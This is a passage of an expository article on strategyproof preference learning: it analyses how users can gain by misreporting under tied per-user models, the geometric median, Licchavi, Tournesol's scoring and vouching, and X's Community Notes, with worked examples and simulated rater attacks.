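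The guarantee depends on two assumptions, simultaneous realizability and leave-one-out identifiability. The first usually means that one model can fit the data of all the participants who share it, and the second that information from all but one participant is enough to determine this model. The system can then work out what the remaining participant should have sent if honest, and detect a lie if the actual message conflicts with it.

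Leaving out each of M participants in turn multiplies the computation by M. To avoid this, Patel and Murhekar propose a second mechanism that works in one step. It relies on a procedure that recovers the clusters of participants, and it still makes honest reporting worthwhile.

The assumptions exclude much of what makes preference learning difficult. If people who share a model sincerely want different things, no model fits them all, and disagreement no longer proves that someone lied. Noisy answers cause a similar problem, since honest people with the same taste will not always give the same answers. The guarantee also covers only one participant lying at a time, so it does not rule out coordinated lying.

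Grouping people by taste could make the first assumption more realistic, but it makes the second harder to meet because each group has fewer members to compare. In the four-user example, the two users who want 6 could confirm each other's reports, but if they disagreed, there would be no way to tell which had lied. The user who wants 10 gains by reporting 13, and nobody else shares that user's taste, so the other three reports can't be used to check what this user says.

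## Per-user models tied to a shared model

A system can give each user a separate model, instead of sorting users into groups, and keep all the models close to a shared one. A user's false answer can then change that user's own model, the shared model and, through it, everyone else's.

### The joint loss

The system learns all the models at once by minimising a joint loss,

Σᵢ fitᵢ(θᵢ) + c Σᵢ gap(θᵢ, ρ).

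θᵢ is user i's model and ρ is the shared model. The first sum measures how poorly each user's model fits that user's answers. The second sum penalises the gap between each user's model and the shared one, and c sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose that each model is a single number, user i reports rᵢ, and both terms are squared distances:

Σᵢ (θᵢ − rᵢ)² + c Σᵢ (θᵢ − ρ)².

For any given ρ, the best θᵢ is (rᵢ + cρ)/(1 + c). The best ρ is the mean of all the θᵢ, which works out to be the mean of the reports, r̄. If λ stands for c/(1 + c), the solution is

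θᵢ = (1 − λ)rᵢ + λr̄ and ρ = r̄.

This is the same blend of a user's own average and the shared average as before, with λ as the pooling weight. If each user gives n answers and the fit term sums the errors over those answers, λ becomes c/(n + c), so the shared average gets less weight as users answer more questions.

The formula is a special case of a result in Hanzely and Richtárik's *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models* (2020). For smooth, strongly convex losses, they proved that each user's model equals the average model minus a multiple of the slope of that user's own loss. They also showed that tied models fit the data at least as well in total as a single shared model. Here the data are the reported answers, so tied models may also fit false answers more closely.

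### How much a user gains by exaggerating

The five users want 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. If λ is 0.5 and everyone is honest, the mean is 5 and the user who wants 9 gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. If this user reports 12.33 instead, the mean rises to 5.67 and the user gets 9. Everyone else's output rises by 0.33.

On a closed scale from 0 to 10, this user can exaggerate by only 1. With honest reports, their output is 4λ below what they want. Raising their report by 1 raises their output by (1 − λ) + λ/5, or 1 − 0.8λ. The most they can gain is therefore the smaller of 4λ and 1 − 0.8λ. This is 0 when λ is 0, peaks at about 0.83 when λ is about 0.21, and falls to 0.2 when λ is 1.

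The same calculation for each of the five users, assuming the other four are honest, gives the following gains. Each gain is the reduction in distance between the user's output and what they want. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not a published finding.

| User wants | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
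| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

For every user, the gain is largest at some λ between 0 and 1. For the user who wants 4, it peaks at 0.95, when λ = 0.95. Users can thus gain more from exaggerating under partial pooling than with isolated models or one shared model. Isolated models already give users what they want, so exaggeration doesn't help. With one shared model, there is a large gap between the output and what a user wants, but each report has little effect on it. With tied models, other users' reports move a user's output away from what they want, and the user's own report still has enough effect to move it back.

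The contrast is sharper in a large crowd. One report then has almost no effect on the mean, so the gain for the user who wants 9 is the smaller of 4λ and 1 − λ. This gain is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and peaks at 0.8 when λ = 0.2. The lie also stays small. At λ = 0.5, the user who wants 9 only has to report 13, whereas a user in a crowd of a million must exaggerate by a million to move a single shared mean by 1.

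If the scale has no limits, all five users can cancel the pooling completely by exaggerating. At λ = 0.5, reports of −1, 1, 3, 9 and 13 give each user exactly what they want. The mean report is still 5, so the shared model doesn't change.

A campaigner who wants the shared value to be 9 has to tell a larger lie, reporting 29 whatever λ is. At λ = 0.5, their own output is then 19. The tie means that campaigners who use their own model get a worse output from it when they lie this way, but it doesn't prevent the lie.

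### Squared and unsquared penalties

In federated learning, participants could falsify either their data or the updates (gradients) they compute from it. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, by Farhadkhani and colleagues, proves that, for tied models, false data can do as much as false updates that settle down over time, even though a participant can adjust updates at every step of training. If a participant can steer the shared model to some target with such updates, some false dataset brings it as close to that target as they like, and the reverse is also true.

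The proof assumes that the losses are convex and that anyone who honestly answers enough questions gets their preferred model. These assumptions hold for linear and logistic regression, but generally not for deep neural networks, except when only the last layer is trained. The result matters for preference learning because most users can supply only answers. False answers are also harder to detect than false updates.

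How far one user can move the shared model depends on the penalty that ties each user's model to it. Each user's model pulls the shared model toward itself, and the shared model settles where the pulls balance. With a squared penalty, as with a squared error, the pull grows with distance and has no upper limit, so one user's report of 29 can hold the shared value at 9 against the other four users.

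If the penalty is the plain distance between a user's model and the shared model, each user pulls on the shared model equally hard at any distance, so one user can't outweigh four who pull the other way. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, one strategic user took over the shared model from ten honest users when the penalty was the squared distance, but failed when it was the plain distance.

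No penalty can remove a liar's influence entirely. Suppose nine users report 0 and one reports 1. If the 1 is a lie, all the honest users agree on 0, so the shared value should be 0. If one of the zeros is a lie, the shared value should be 1/9, the mean of the honest users' reports. The reports are the same in both cases, so any method is wrong in at least one. More generally, if F of N users may lie, no algorithm can guarantee an error below F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models.

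### The geometric median

Limiting each user's influence on the shared model doesn't guarantee that honest reporting is each user's best strategy. If everyone has answered enough questions and the penalty is the straight-line distance between each user's model and the shared one, the shared model is the geometric median of the users' models, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This is strategyproof when each model is a single number, because it is then the ordinary median, but *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) explains that it is not strategyproof when models have several numbers.

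Each user pulls on the geometric median with a force of 1, so a report determines only the direction of the pull. The shared model moves most easily along a dimension on which opinions are widely spread, because users far away on either side keep pulling in nearly the same directions as it shifts. A user may therefore do better by aiming more along that dimension than by pulling straight towards their preferred model.

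In a simple example with three users and a model described by two numbers, a user who reports honestly ends up almost 1.15 times as far from their preferred model as they would with the best lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large in other examples, so the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α. The largest gains are unlikely in practice because they require the user's preferred model to be at a very precise point. But if everyone misreports along the most polarised dimension, the reports could spread out further along it, which would strengthen the incentive to misreport that way. Eventually, the vote might ignore every other dimension.

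For large crowds, El-Mhamdi and colleagues obtain a guarantee that depends on how spread out the reports are. Let the matrix S describe how steeply the other users' average distance rises as the shared model moves away from its best position. If Λ is the ratio of the steepest rise to the gentlest, then for models with two numbers they define

skew(S) = (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1.

This is 0 if the rise is the same in all directions, 0.25 for Λ = 4, and 4.05 for Λ = 100. In more dimensions, the skew is at least this large and at most Λ − 1. By the theorem, with enough users, the geometric median is, with high probability, α-strategyproof for any α slightly above the skew. This holds if the models have at least five numbers and the users' reports come independently from a smooth distribution.

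The guarantee weakens if users care most about the dimensions on which they are most divided, as they often do in politics. The designer can compensate by rescaling the dimensions before taking the geometric median, so that pulls along polarised dimensions count for less. With the right rescaling, the geometric median becomes strategyproof in the limit of many users, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether this rescaling always exists and how to find it.

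### Licchavi's penalty

*Strategyproof Learning* proposes tied models with a different penalty, in a system called Licchavi, after a clan in ancient India known for an early form of democracy. Licchavi minimises

Σᵢ fitᵢ(θᵢ) + w Σᵢ Σₖ √(δᵢ² + (θᵢₖ − ρₖ)²),

where θᵢₖ and ρₖ are the k-th numbers in user i's model and the shared one. The constant w sets the strength of the penalty, and δᵢ = δ/√(1 + nᵢ) shrinks as the number of answers nᵢ grows.

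The square root is called a pseudo-Huber penalty. It behaves like a squared distance for gaps much smaller than δᵢ and like a plain distance for much larger ones. Licchavi applies it coordinate-wise, meaning separately to each number in the model. If z is the gap on one number, the user pulls the shared model's number with a force of

w z / √(δᵢ² + z²).

This is always less than w. Farhadkhani and colleagues connect the cap to a fairness principle that gives each person at most one unit of force.

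Users who have given few answers pull more weakly, because the system has less data on what they want. With w = 1 and δ = 10, a user whose model differs from the shared one by 1 pulls with a force of 0.1 before answering anything, 0.71 after 99 answers and 0.995 after 9,999. So a new fake account has little influence until it has given many answers. But the cap applies to each account, so a person with ten active accounts can pull ten times as hard, which is why Farhadkhani and colleagues insist on data from verified users.

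### How enough answers protect a user

The cap also limits the shared model's pull on a user's model to a force of w per number. The pull of the user's own answers grows with each answer, so a user who answers enough questions honestly will get a model close to their preferred one, however much others lie.

Suppose a user's model is a single number θ with a fit term of n(θ − r)²/2, where r is the average of the user's n answers. Under Licchavi, the shared model can shift θ by at most w/n, which is 0.1 with w = 1 and ten answers. Under a squared penalty of (θ − ρ)²/2, the user who wants 9 would get 8.64 after ten answers if the shared value ρ were 5, and 99 if liars moved it to 1,000. Under Licchavi, the user would still get a number within 0.1 of 9, apart from the noise in their own answers.

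For models with d numbers, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the distance between a user's model and their preferred one is, with high probability, at most

(Bnᵃ + w√d)/(An)

once n is large enough. A, B and a depend on the type of question, and a is less than 1, so the bound falls towards zero as n grows. The first term comes from noise in the user's answers and the second from the shared model. Other users' answers don't appear in the bound. With a squared penalty, a user can also recover their preferred model eventually, but the number of answers this takes depends on what others report.

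Users have a small incentive to misreport to improve their own outputs until the errors in their per-user models are negligible. For example, a user whose number is 0.1 too low after ten answers can correct it by exaggerating by 0.1. The formal guarantees don't apply before that point.

### When honesty is the best policy

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is strategyproof if each user's loss is separable, meaning that it splits into one part for each number in the model. The guarantee also requires that a user's preferred model can be learned from enough honest answers. It covers attempts to move the shared model or any particular user's model.

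Each part of the loss involves only one number, so the proof can treat the numbers one at a time. With everyone else's answers fixed, a strategic user can pull the shared number with a force of at most w, so they can move it only to values where the other users' combined pull is at most w. These values form an interval. If the user reports a value inside the interval, the shared number takes that value. Otherwise, it ends up at the nearer end of the interval. An honest report therefore brings the shared number as close as possible to what the user wants.

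When the shared number moves, another user's number either moves in the same direction or stays where it is. Honest reporting therefore also brings that number as close as possible to what the strategic user wants. If honest reporting is best for each number separately, it also minimises the straight-line distance between the whole models.

A model with a single number is always separable. If all five users have answered enough questions, Licchavi gives each of them a separate value that matches what they want, and the shared value is the median, 4. Users then have no reason to lie to correct their own output, and a campaigner can't gain by lying because the shared value is a median.

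Most preference data do not give a separable loss. Suppose a chatbot's model has one number for detail and one for formality. The loss is separable if every question concerns just one of them, but not if a user rates whole replies that vary in both, because the same rating can reflect more detail or more formality. Comparisons don't give a separable loss either, because the choice between two films depends on the difference between their scores.

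To get around this, the researchers suggest that when there are many users, the system could choose a different set of coordinates for each one, so that the combined loss of all the other users approximately splits along those coordinates. They leave open how to compute the coordinates and how good the approximation is.

### A lie that helps a hundredfold

Without separability, Licchavi is not α-strategyproof for any α. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this with an example that has three users and two numbers, x and y. Two users are honest and gave identical answers. Their answers require y to be almost exactly 100 times x, but only mildly favour lower values along that line. Together, these two users pull y down with a force of 1, which is also the most force the third user can exert on either number.

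The third user wants x = 0 and y = 1. Leaving out some very small terms, the joint loss for shared models on the line, with y between 0 and 1, is

y + (1 − y) + |y/100 − reported x|.

The first term is the honest users' preference for lower values, and the other two are the gaps between the shared model and the third user's report. The first two terms add up to 1, so the tiny third term determines the best y. If the third user honestly reports x = 0, the best y is 0 and the shared model is (0, 0), a distance of 1 from what they want. If they report x = 0.01 instead, the best y is 1 and the shared model is (0.01, 1), a distance of 0.01 from what they want.

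Replacing 100 with larger numbers increases the gain without limit. The lie shifts the honest users' own models in the same way, so it also works for someone who wants to change other people's outputs.

The example works only because the opposing pulls nearly balance. If the honest users' pull on y were below 0.99, the third user would get (0.01, 1) by being honest, and if it were above 1.01, no lie would help. Gains of this size are therefore probably rare, though a user who knew the other users' answers could tell when one was possible.

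The lie also works only because the two honest users' answers leave x or y uncertain. If their answers had firmly fixed both numbers, their models would hardly move. The shared model would then be close to the median of each number separately, and the lie would fail. So the guarantee is weakest when many users have given incomplete answers, which is when tying their models to a shared one is most useful.

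### Crookedness

For large crowds, Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a bound that compares Licchavi directly with the geometric median. One user can barely move the shared model in a large crowd. Near its minimum, the other users' combined loss should therefore look like a smooth bowl, whose shape they again describe with a matrix S. Against a bowl of this shape, they prove that Licchavi is α-strategyproof with α equal to the "crookedness" of S:

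crooked(S) = maxₓ min_y 1/cos(angle between x and Sy) − 1,

where each number in y must have the same sign as the corresponding number in x. The skew of S has the same formula, except that y must equal x. Since crookedness allows a choice of y, it can't be larger than the skew.

The table applies both definitions to models with two parameters, where the bowl is 100 times steeper in one direction than in the perpendicular direction.

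| Steepest direction | α for the geometric median (skew) | α for Licchavi (crookedness) |
|---|---|---|
| Along one of the two numbers | 4.05 | 0 |
| Halfway between them | 4.05 | 0.40 |
| About 6 degrees from one of them | 4.05 | 4.05 |

Rotating the bowl doesn't affect the geometric median, because straight-line distance doesn't depend on direction. Licchavi's bound depends on how the bowl lines up with the coordinate axes, and a small rotation can remove its whole advantage. The example with x and y has such a rotation.

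Farhadkhani and colleagues left for future work the proof that replacing a real crowd's loss with a bowl-shaped one doesn't affect the result. The crookedness bound is therefore proven only for the simplified problem, and the argument that it applies to Licchavi is plausible but unproven.

Treating each number separately also has a drawback, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate with a budget. Suppose three users divide a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. The median for every project is 0, so the coordinate-wise median spends nothing. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget. A designer may prefer the geometric median, despite its weaker guarantees, when the numbers only make sense in combination.

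### What the theorems and the experiment support

The abstract of *Strategyproof Learning* goes too far in saying that "no user can gain much" by answering Licchavi's questions falsely. The theorems support this only for separable losses and honest users who have answered enough questions. For other losses, the paper proves that a lie can help a user by an arbitrarily large factor, and its more reassuring result for large numbers of users depends on the unproved step. Licchavi does, however, limit how hard each user can pull on the shared model in every case.

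To test accuracy, Farhadkhani and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small language model for each of 100 Twitter users, using tweets each had posted around the 2016 US presidential election. They measured how often the next word was among the model's top three predictions. Licchavi and a squared penalty improved this measure by similar amounts, which suggests that limiting each user's pull need not make predictions worse. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to lie, so it didn't test honesty. The model's loss also wasn't separable, because predicting one word makes all the others less likely.

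### Limits on influence in later work

Some of the same researchers later focused on limiting each voter's influence. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies votes on so many items that most voters score only a few. If only one person scores an item, a plain median lets that person decide the result. The paper instead requires that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a chosen amount L.

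A quadratically regularised median meets this requirement for a single item. It chooses the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σᵢ |z − rᵢ|.

With L = 0.1, one voter who reports 10 moves the score from 0 to only 0.1, and it takes 100 such voters to bring it to 10. For a single item, honesty is still the best policy, because Chen and colleagues showed that adding a convex penalty to a median preserves strategyproofness. But the full method first adjusts for the fact that some voters are harsher than others, and the paper proves a limit on influence for it, not that honesty is best. (Tournesol, a platform where people compare videos, used Licchavi for its scores in 2021, according to *Tournesol* (2021), and *Solidago* (2022) describes a later version that uses the regularised median.)

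Another way to limit influence is to learn the shared model first and tie the personal models to it afterwards. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) does this with a squared penalty on the distance between each personal model and the shared one. In experiments where some participants sent corrupted data or updates, Ditto's test accuracy for honest participants was on average about 6 percentage points higher than that of the best method designed to resist such attacks. A weaker tie protects users better from a corrupted shared model, but they benefit less from other people's data.

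Since the first step is separate, the designer can use a median there, which makes the shared value 4 for the five users. At λ = 0.5, the user who wants 9 gets 6.5 by reporting honestly and 9 by reporting 14. This lie doesn't move the median, because 9 and 14 are both above it. The other users can also get what they want by exaggerating away from 4, and the shared value stays the same. Users still have the own-output motive to misreport, but acting on it no longer harms anyone else.

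The pooling weight itself should also depend on how many users may be hostile. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, extend the earlier formula for the best λ. Let v be the variance of a user's own average, b the user's distance from the honest crowd's mean, and Δ² the average squared distance of honest users from that mean. For a large crowd, the weight that minimises their bound on the error is

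λ* = v / ((1 + κ)v + b² + κΔ²).

κ measures how far hostile users can distort the shared average. For good methods, it is roughly proportional to their share of all users. The user who wants 4 and has given two answers has v = 2 and b² = 1, and the five tastes give Δ² = 6.8. Without hostile users, the best weight is 0.67, as before. It falls to 0.42 with κ = 0.2 and to 0.27 with κ = 0.5. Even then, some pooling can help. In a simulation with 600 participants, 150 of them hostile, a well-chosen λ halved the error compared with using only each participant's own data.

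Lowering λ reduces how much a user's lie affects other users, but it can increase how much the liar gains. In the five-user example, cutting λ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the effect of a one-point lie on each other user's output from 0.16 to 0.1. But on the closed scale, the most a user can gain by lying rises from 0.36 to 0.6 for the user who wants 9, and from 0.72 to 1.2 for the user who wants 2.

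## Tournesol and Community Notes: personal and shared scores learned together

Tournesol and Community Notes are public platforms that use people's ratings both to model each contributor and to produce one result for everyone. On Tournesol, a research project, volunteers compare YouTube videos, and the system computes personal scores for each contributor and a shared score for each video. On Community Notes, users of X rate short notes that other users write to correct or explain posts. X then shows the notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

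Contributors to both Tournesol and Community Notes mainly have the other-output motive. A Community Note appears to everyone or to nobody, so a false rating can benefit the rater only by changing what everyone on the platform sees. Tournesol's shared scores also reach people who have never compared a video, since its browser extension displays recommendations on YouTube even to people without an account.

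### Tournesol's first version

A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider to say which one the platform should recommend more widely. At 0 the left video is far better, at 50 the two are equal, and at 100 the right one is far better. The system converts the slider's position into a number r from −1 to 1. In the version that *Tournesol* described in 2021, it then found all the personal and shared scores at once by minimising

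Σ ln(1 + exp(−r × d)) + Σ wᵢᵥ |θᵢᵥ − ρᵥ| + Σ ρᵥ².

The first sum runs over all comparisons, and d is the contributor's personal score for the right video minus their score for the left one. This sum uses the Bradley–Terry formula adapted to a slider. The second sum ties θᵢᵥ, contributor i's score for video v, to the shared score ρᵥ with a plain distance, as in Licchavi. The last sum pulls shared scores towards zero, so that a handful of people cannot give a video an extreme score.

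The weight wᵢᵥ is R/(R + 3), where R is the number of times the contributor has compared that video. Three comparisons give half the maximum weight, and nine give three quarters.

The formula shows which reports help someone promote a video. The table gives the video's shared score when nobody else has compared any of the videos involved.

| What the contributor reports | Shared score of the promoted video |
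|---|---|
| One comparison, slider at 55 | 0.025 |
| One comparison, slider at 75 | 0.118 |
| One comparison, slider at 100 | 0.125 |
| Comparisons with nine different videos, slider at 100 each time | 0.375 |

A contributor who slightly prefers the video can increase their effect fivefold by pushing the slider to the end, though most of that gain comes in the first half of the movement. Repeating the comparison with other videos has a larger effect, but the score stays below 0.5 however many comparisons they add.

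The 2021 paper acknowledges that Licchavi's strategyproofness theorem "does not quite apply" to Tournesol, mainly because each comparison involves two scores. A contributor who raises one video's score also lowers another's, and can choose which video to lower. A slider left at 50 also had no effect on the scores, although the contributor probably meant that the two videos deserved similar scores.

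Only verified contributors could change the shared scores. Unverified users' comparisons counted towards their own personal scores, which the system pulled towards the shared ones. These users could therefore gain from lying only if it improved their own recommendations.

### Putting scores on a common scale

People also use the slider differently. The 2021 paper shows two contributors who judged similar videos, but one kept the slider near the middle while the other used the ends. This matters because most contributors judge few videos. If only very strict reviewers compare a mathematics video, it may look less reliable than a worse video on another subject whose reviewers are more lenient.

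The later pipeline, Solidago, splits the first version's single calculation into separate steps. In an early description in the 2022 paper *Tournesol*, it first assigns voting rights, then turns each person's comparisons into personal scores using a generalised Bradley–Terry model, which can treat a slider in the middle as evidence that two scores are close. It then rescales the personal scores and combines them into shared ones. Because personal scores are calculated before shared ones, contributors no longer have to exaggerate to offset a pull towards the crowd.

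The rescaling relies on videos that several people have judged. Suppose a cautious contributor gives two videos personal scores of 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. The gaps are 0.5 and 2, so multiplying the first contributor's scores by 4 makes the gaps equal, and subtracting 1 then makes the scores match. The system can apply the same adjustment to videos that only the first contributor has judged. In practice, it combines comparisons with many other people and limits how far any one of them can shift someone else's scale.

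The method comes from *Robust Sparse Voting*. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues require the system to limit each person's influence. If everyone shares a preference, the system must also recover it once enough people take part, even if each person scores only a few items and does so in their own style.

### Who gets a vote on Tournesol

The limit on each contributor's influence does little good if one person can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol therefore gives more trust to people with email addresses from organisations where creating many fake accounts would be hard, such as the World Health Organization. Gmail addresses do not qualify. Members can also vouch that another account belongs to a real person who has no other account.

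According to Tournesol's *Trust propagation* documentation, an account with a trusted address starts with a trust score of 0.8, and no score can exceed 1. By default, a member with trust T who vouches for m people passes 0.8T/(5 + m) to each of them. The 5 represents five imaginary people whom every member vouches for. When a member vouches for few real people, much of the trust goes to the imaginary ones, so vouching for one more person only slightly reduces what the others receive.

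A newcomer with a Gmail address therefore gets a trust score of 0.11 if one member with a score of 0.8 vouches for them and for nobody else. If that member instead vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, the fakes get a combined score of 0.64. They can raise this by vouching for each other. But the combined score of the member and all the fakes can never exceed 4, because each round of vouching passes on at most 80 per cent of the trust.

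The shared score of a video is then the quadratically regularised median described earlier, except that each contributor pulls in proportion to their voting right. Each unit of net pull moves the score by L from zero, but never past the scores given by the contributors pulling it. Suppose voting rights equal trust scores, L is 0.1, and 30 contributors with trusted addresses, each with a trust score of 0.8, all give a video 5. Their combined pull is 30 × 0.8 = 24, so the shared score is 24 × 0.1 = 2.4. If 1,000 fake accounts give the video −5, the result depends on the voting rights the system assigns them.

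| Weight of the fake accounts | Shared score |
|---|---|
| No fake accounts | 2.4 |
| 1,000 accounts, each with the weight of a full vote | −5 |
| 1,000 accounts, weighted by trust from one dishonest member | 2.34 |
| The most that member and the accounts could do by vouching for each other | 2.0 |

This protection also limits honest contributors. All 30 wanted the video to score 5, but that would take 63 such contributors. A good video with a small audience gets a low score for the same reason as a video promoted by a fake campaign.

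These limits follow from the formulas and don't show how well the platform withstands a real campaign. Tournesol is also a less attractive target than X. The Firefox version of its extension lists about 1,700 users, while 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025. The project was still active in November 2025, when Tournesol updated the Chrome version.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement across camps

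A rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the matrix factorisation model in X's open-source code, which predicts the rating of note n by rater u as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings without asking raters about their politics. If both numbers have the same sign, the model predicts that the rater will like the note. The note's intercept, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and shared viewpoints explain.

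The algorithm chooses these numbers to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the viewpoint numbers, so when either could explain a pattern of ratings, the fit relies more on the viewpoint numbers. Under the basic rule, Community Notes shows a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 90 people in camp A, with a viewpoint of 1, and 10 people in camp B, with a viewpoint of −1, rate a note. If everyone is equally lenient and we ignore the penalty, the model matches the average rating in each camp. The intercept is then the midpoint between the two averages minus μ, and μ is 0.17 in X's data. If everyone in camp A finds the note helpful and nobody in camp B does, the midpoint is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.33. X does not show the note, although 90 per cent of its raters found it helpful.

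### The value of posing as an opponent

In this example, camp B's ten ratings count as much as camp A's ninety. Members of camp A therefore have a reason to rate other notes the way camp B does, so that the algorithm places them in camp B. The table shows how little help members who do this would need to provide in two cases, under the same simplifying assumptions.

| Ratings | Camp A: helpful | Camp B: helpful | Intercept iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ | Shown? |
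|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| Same note, plus two supporters who pose as camp B | 90 of 90 | 2 of 12 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Note with support in both camps | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 0.53 | 0 | Yes |
| Same note, plus seven opponents who pose as camp B | 63 of 90 | 7 of 17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | No |

If the two supporters had rated from camp A, their true camp, their ratings would have changed nothing. If the seven opponents had rated from camp A, they would also have failed, and the intercept would have been about 0.5.

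A member of camp A can pose as a member of camp B by siding with it on notes that divide the camps. These notes reveal the most about a rater's viewpoint but rarely qualify for display, so there is little risk that the false ratings will help camp B's notes to appear.

X has a reputation rule, the "helpfulness filter", which drops raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the helpful or unhelpful status that the algorithm gives the notes. This stops people who rate everything falsely, as long as they are too few to change the statuses. But someone whose ratings match on two notes out of three can lie about the third, and a coordinated group may need to lie about only a few chosen notes.

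The filter also gives raters a new reason to misreport. A person who expects a good note to fail can protect their standing by rating it unhelpful. Hao and Duan's weights for labelers create a similar incentive.

### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Researchers can't tell from real ratings who is lying, so Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ones. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as they are on X. Because the team set every note's true helpfulness and viewpoint, they knew which notes the algorithm should have shown.

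The algorithm made many mistakes even when all raters were honest. In a small test where 2,000 people each rated 2,000 notes, it hid only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. With realistically sparse ratings, it hid 30 to 40 per cent under favourable conditions and over 80 per cent when raters differed greatly in leniency. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it showed were unhelpful by its own standard. But under favourable conditions, the notes it showed were on average almost as helpful as the ones it should have shown, which means many of these errors involved notes close to the cutoff.

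Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who swapped the labels "helpful" and "not helpful" on notes that deserved to appear and rated the others honestly. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm hid every helpful note. The filter removed most of these raters when their share was lower, but above that level they had shifted the consensus so far that their ratings looked normal.

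A coordinated group attacked only helpful notes from one side.

| Outcome | No bad raters | Over 20 per cent coordinated bad raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targeted notes that the algorithm showed | About 20 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| Share of other notes that it showed | About 20 per cent | About the same, or slightly higher |

Coordinated raters began to damage the targeted notes when they made up around 5 per cent of raters. Hiding 90 per cent of those notes took between 5 and 19 per cent of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mainly rated notes from one side. Switching off the filter made little difference. Even where the filter removed many of the coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

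The simulated bad raters were scattered at random, whereas real ones can concentrate on a few notes. A campaign would need about 58,000 people to make up five per cent of everyone who has rated notes on X, but a dozen could supply a sixth of the ratings on an average note, which has 71. Truong and colleagues did not test attacks on single notes, or raters who pose as members of the other camp. However, their bad raters knew exactly which notes were truly helpful, and real ones do not.

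A platform could make such gatherings harder by changing how it distributes notes to raters. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), which compares the systems of X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube, includes options such as showing contributors a feed of notes that need ratings and notifying them to review a specific note. If more ratings came from people the platform had picked, a group would find it harder to dominate the ratings on a note of its choice.

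The figures from X fit the simulations but do not confirm them. Truong and colleagues cite research finding that only 8.3 per cent of notes written between January 2021 and January 2025 were ever shown, after an average delay of 26 hours. They also cite press reports of politically motivated down-rating. But a note can also stay hidden because it is poor, because too few people rated it, or because raters sincerely disagree. Earlier studies have generally found the notes that do appear to be accurate, but they provide little evidence about the good notes that the system hides.

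### Sincere and strategic minorities

On Tournesol, a minority's ratings have the same limited influence whether or not they are sincere. The system doesn't discard outliers, so people with unusual tastes have some influence on a shared score, but they cannot outvote the majority. They can still get suitable recommendations by choosing how much weight to give each of ten criteria, such as reliability or entertainment.

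Tournesol instead distinguishes people by identity, which excludes many sincere contributors. The 2021 paper acknowledges that Tournesol's rule on email addresses shut out most potential contributors. It also predicts that young men interested in technology would be overrepresented, and discusses giving more weight to votes from underrepresented groups and experts. Since contributors state their own demographic details and degrees, this weighting would give campaigners a reason to lie about those as well.

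Community Notes gives a minority far more power if it differs from the majority on the one scale the model uses. Ten sincere members of camp B can stop a partisan note from being shown publicly, as the designers intended, but this power also gives other users a reason to pose as members of camp B.

A minority that differs in some other way gets no such protection. Truong and colleagues point out that people's biases also follow race, gender, age and income, which a single number may not capture. Suppose members of a small ethnic group recognise an insult in notes that both political camps find helpful. The model cannot attribute their low ratings to a political viewpoint, so it may treat these members as harsh or unreliable raters. If they disagree often enough, the filter may remove them.

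Truong and colleagues suggest looking for raters who undervalue notes that the system shows, but such a filter could remove these people too. They also suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes shown from one side. That could reveal a campaign without judging individual raters, but it requires knowing which side each note is on, and the algorithm's estimates of this can be inaccurate. The researchers therefore recommend checking notes' viewpoints outside the rating system.
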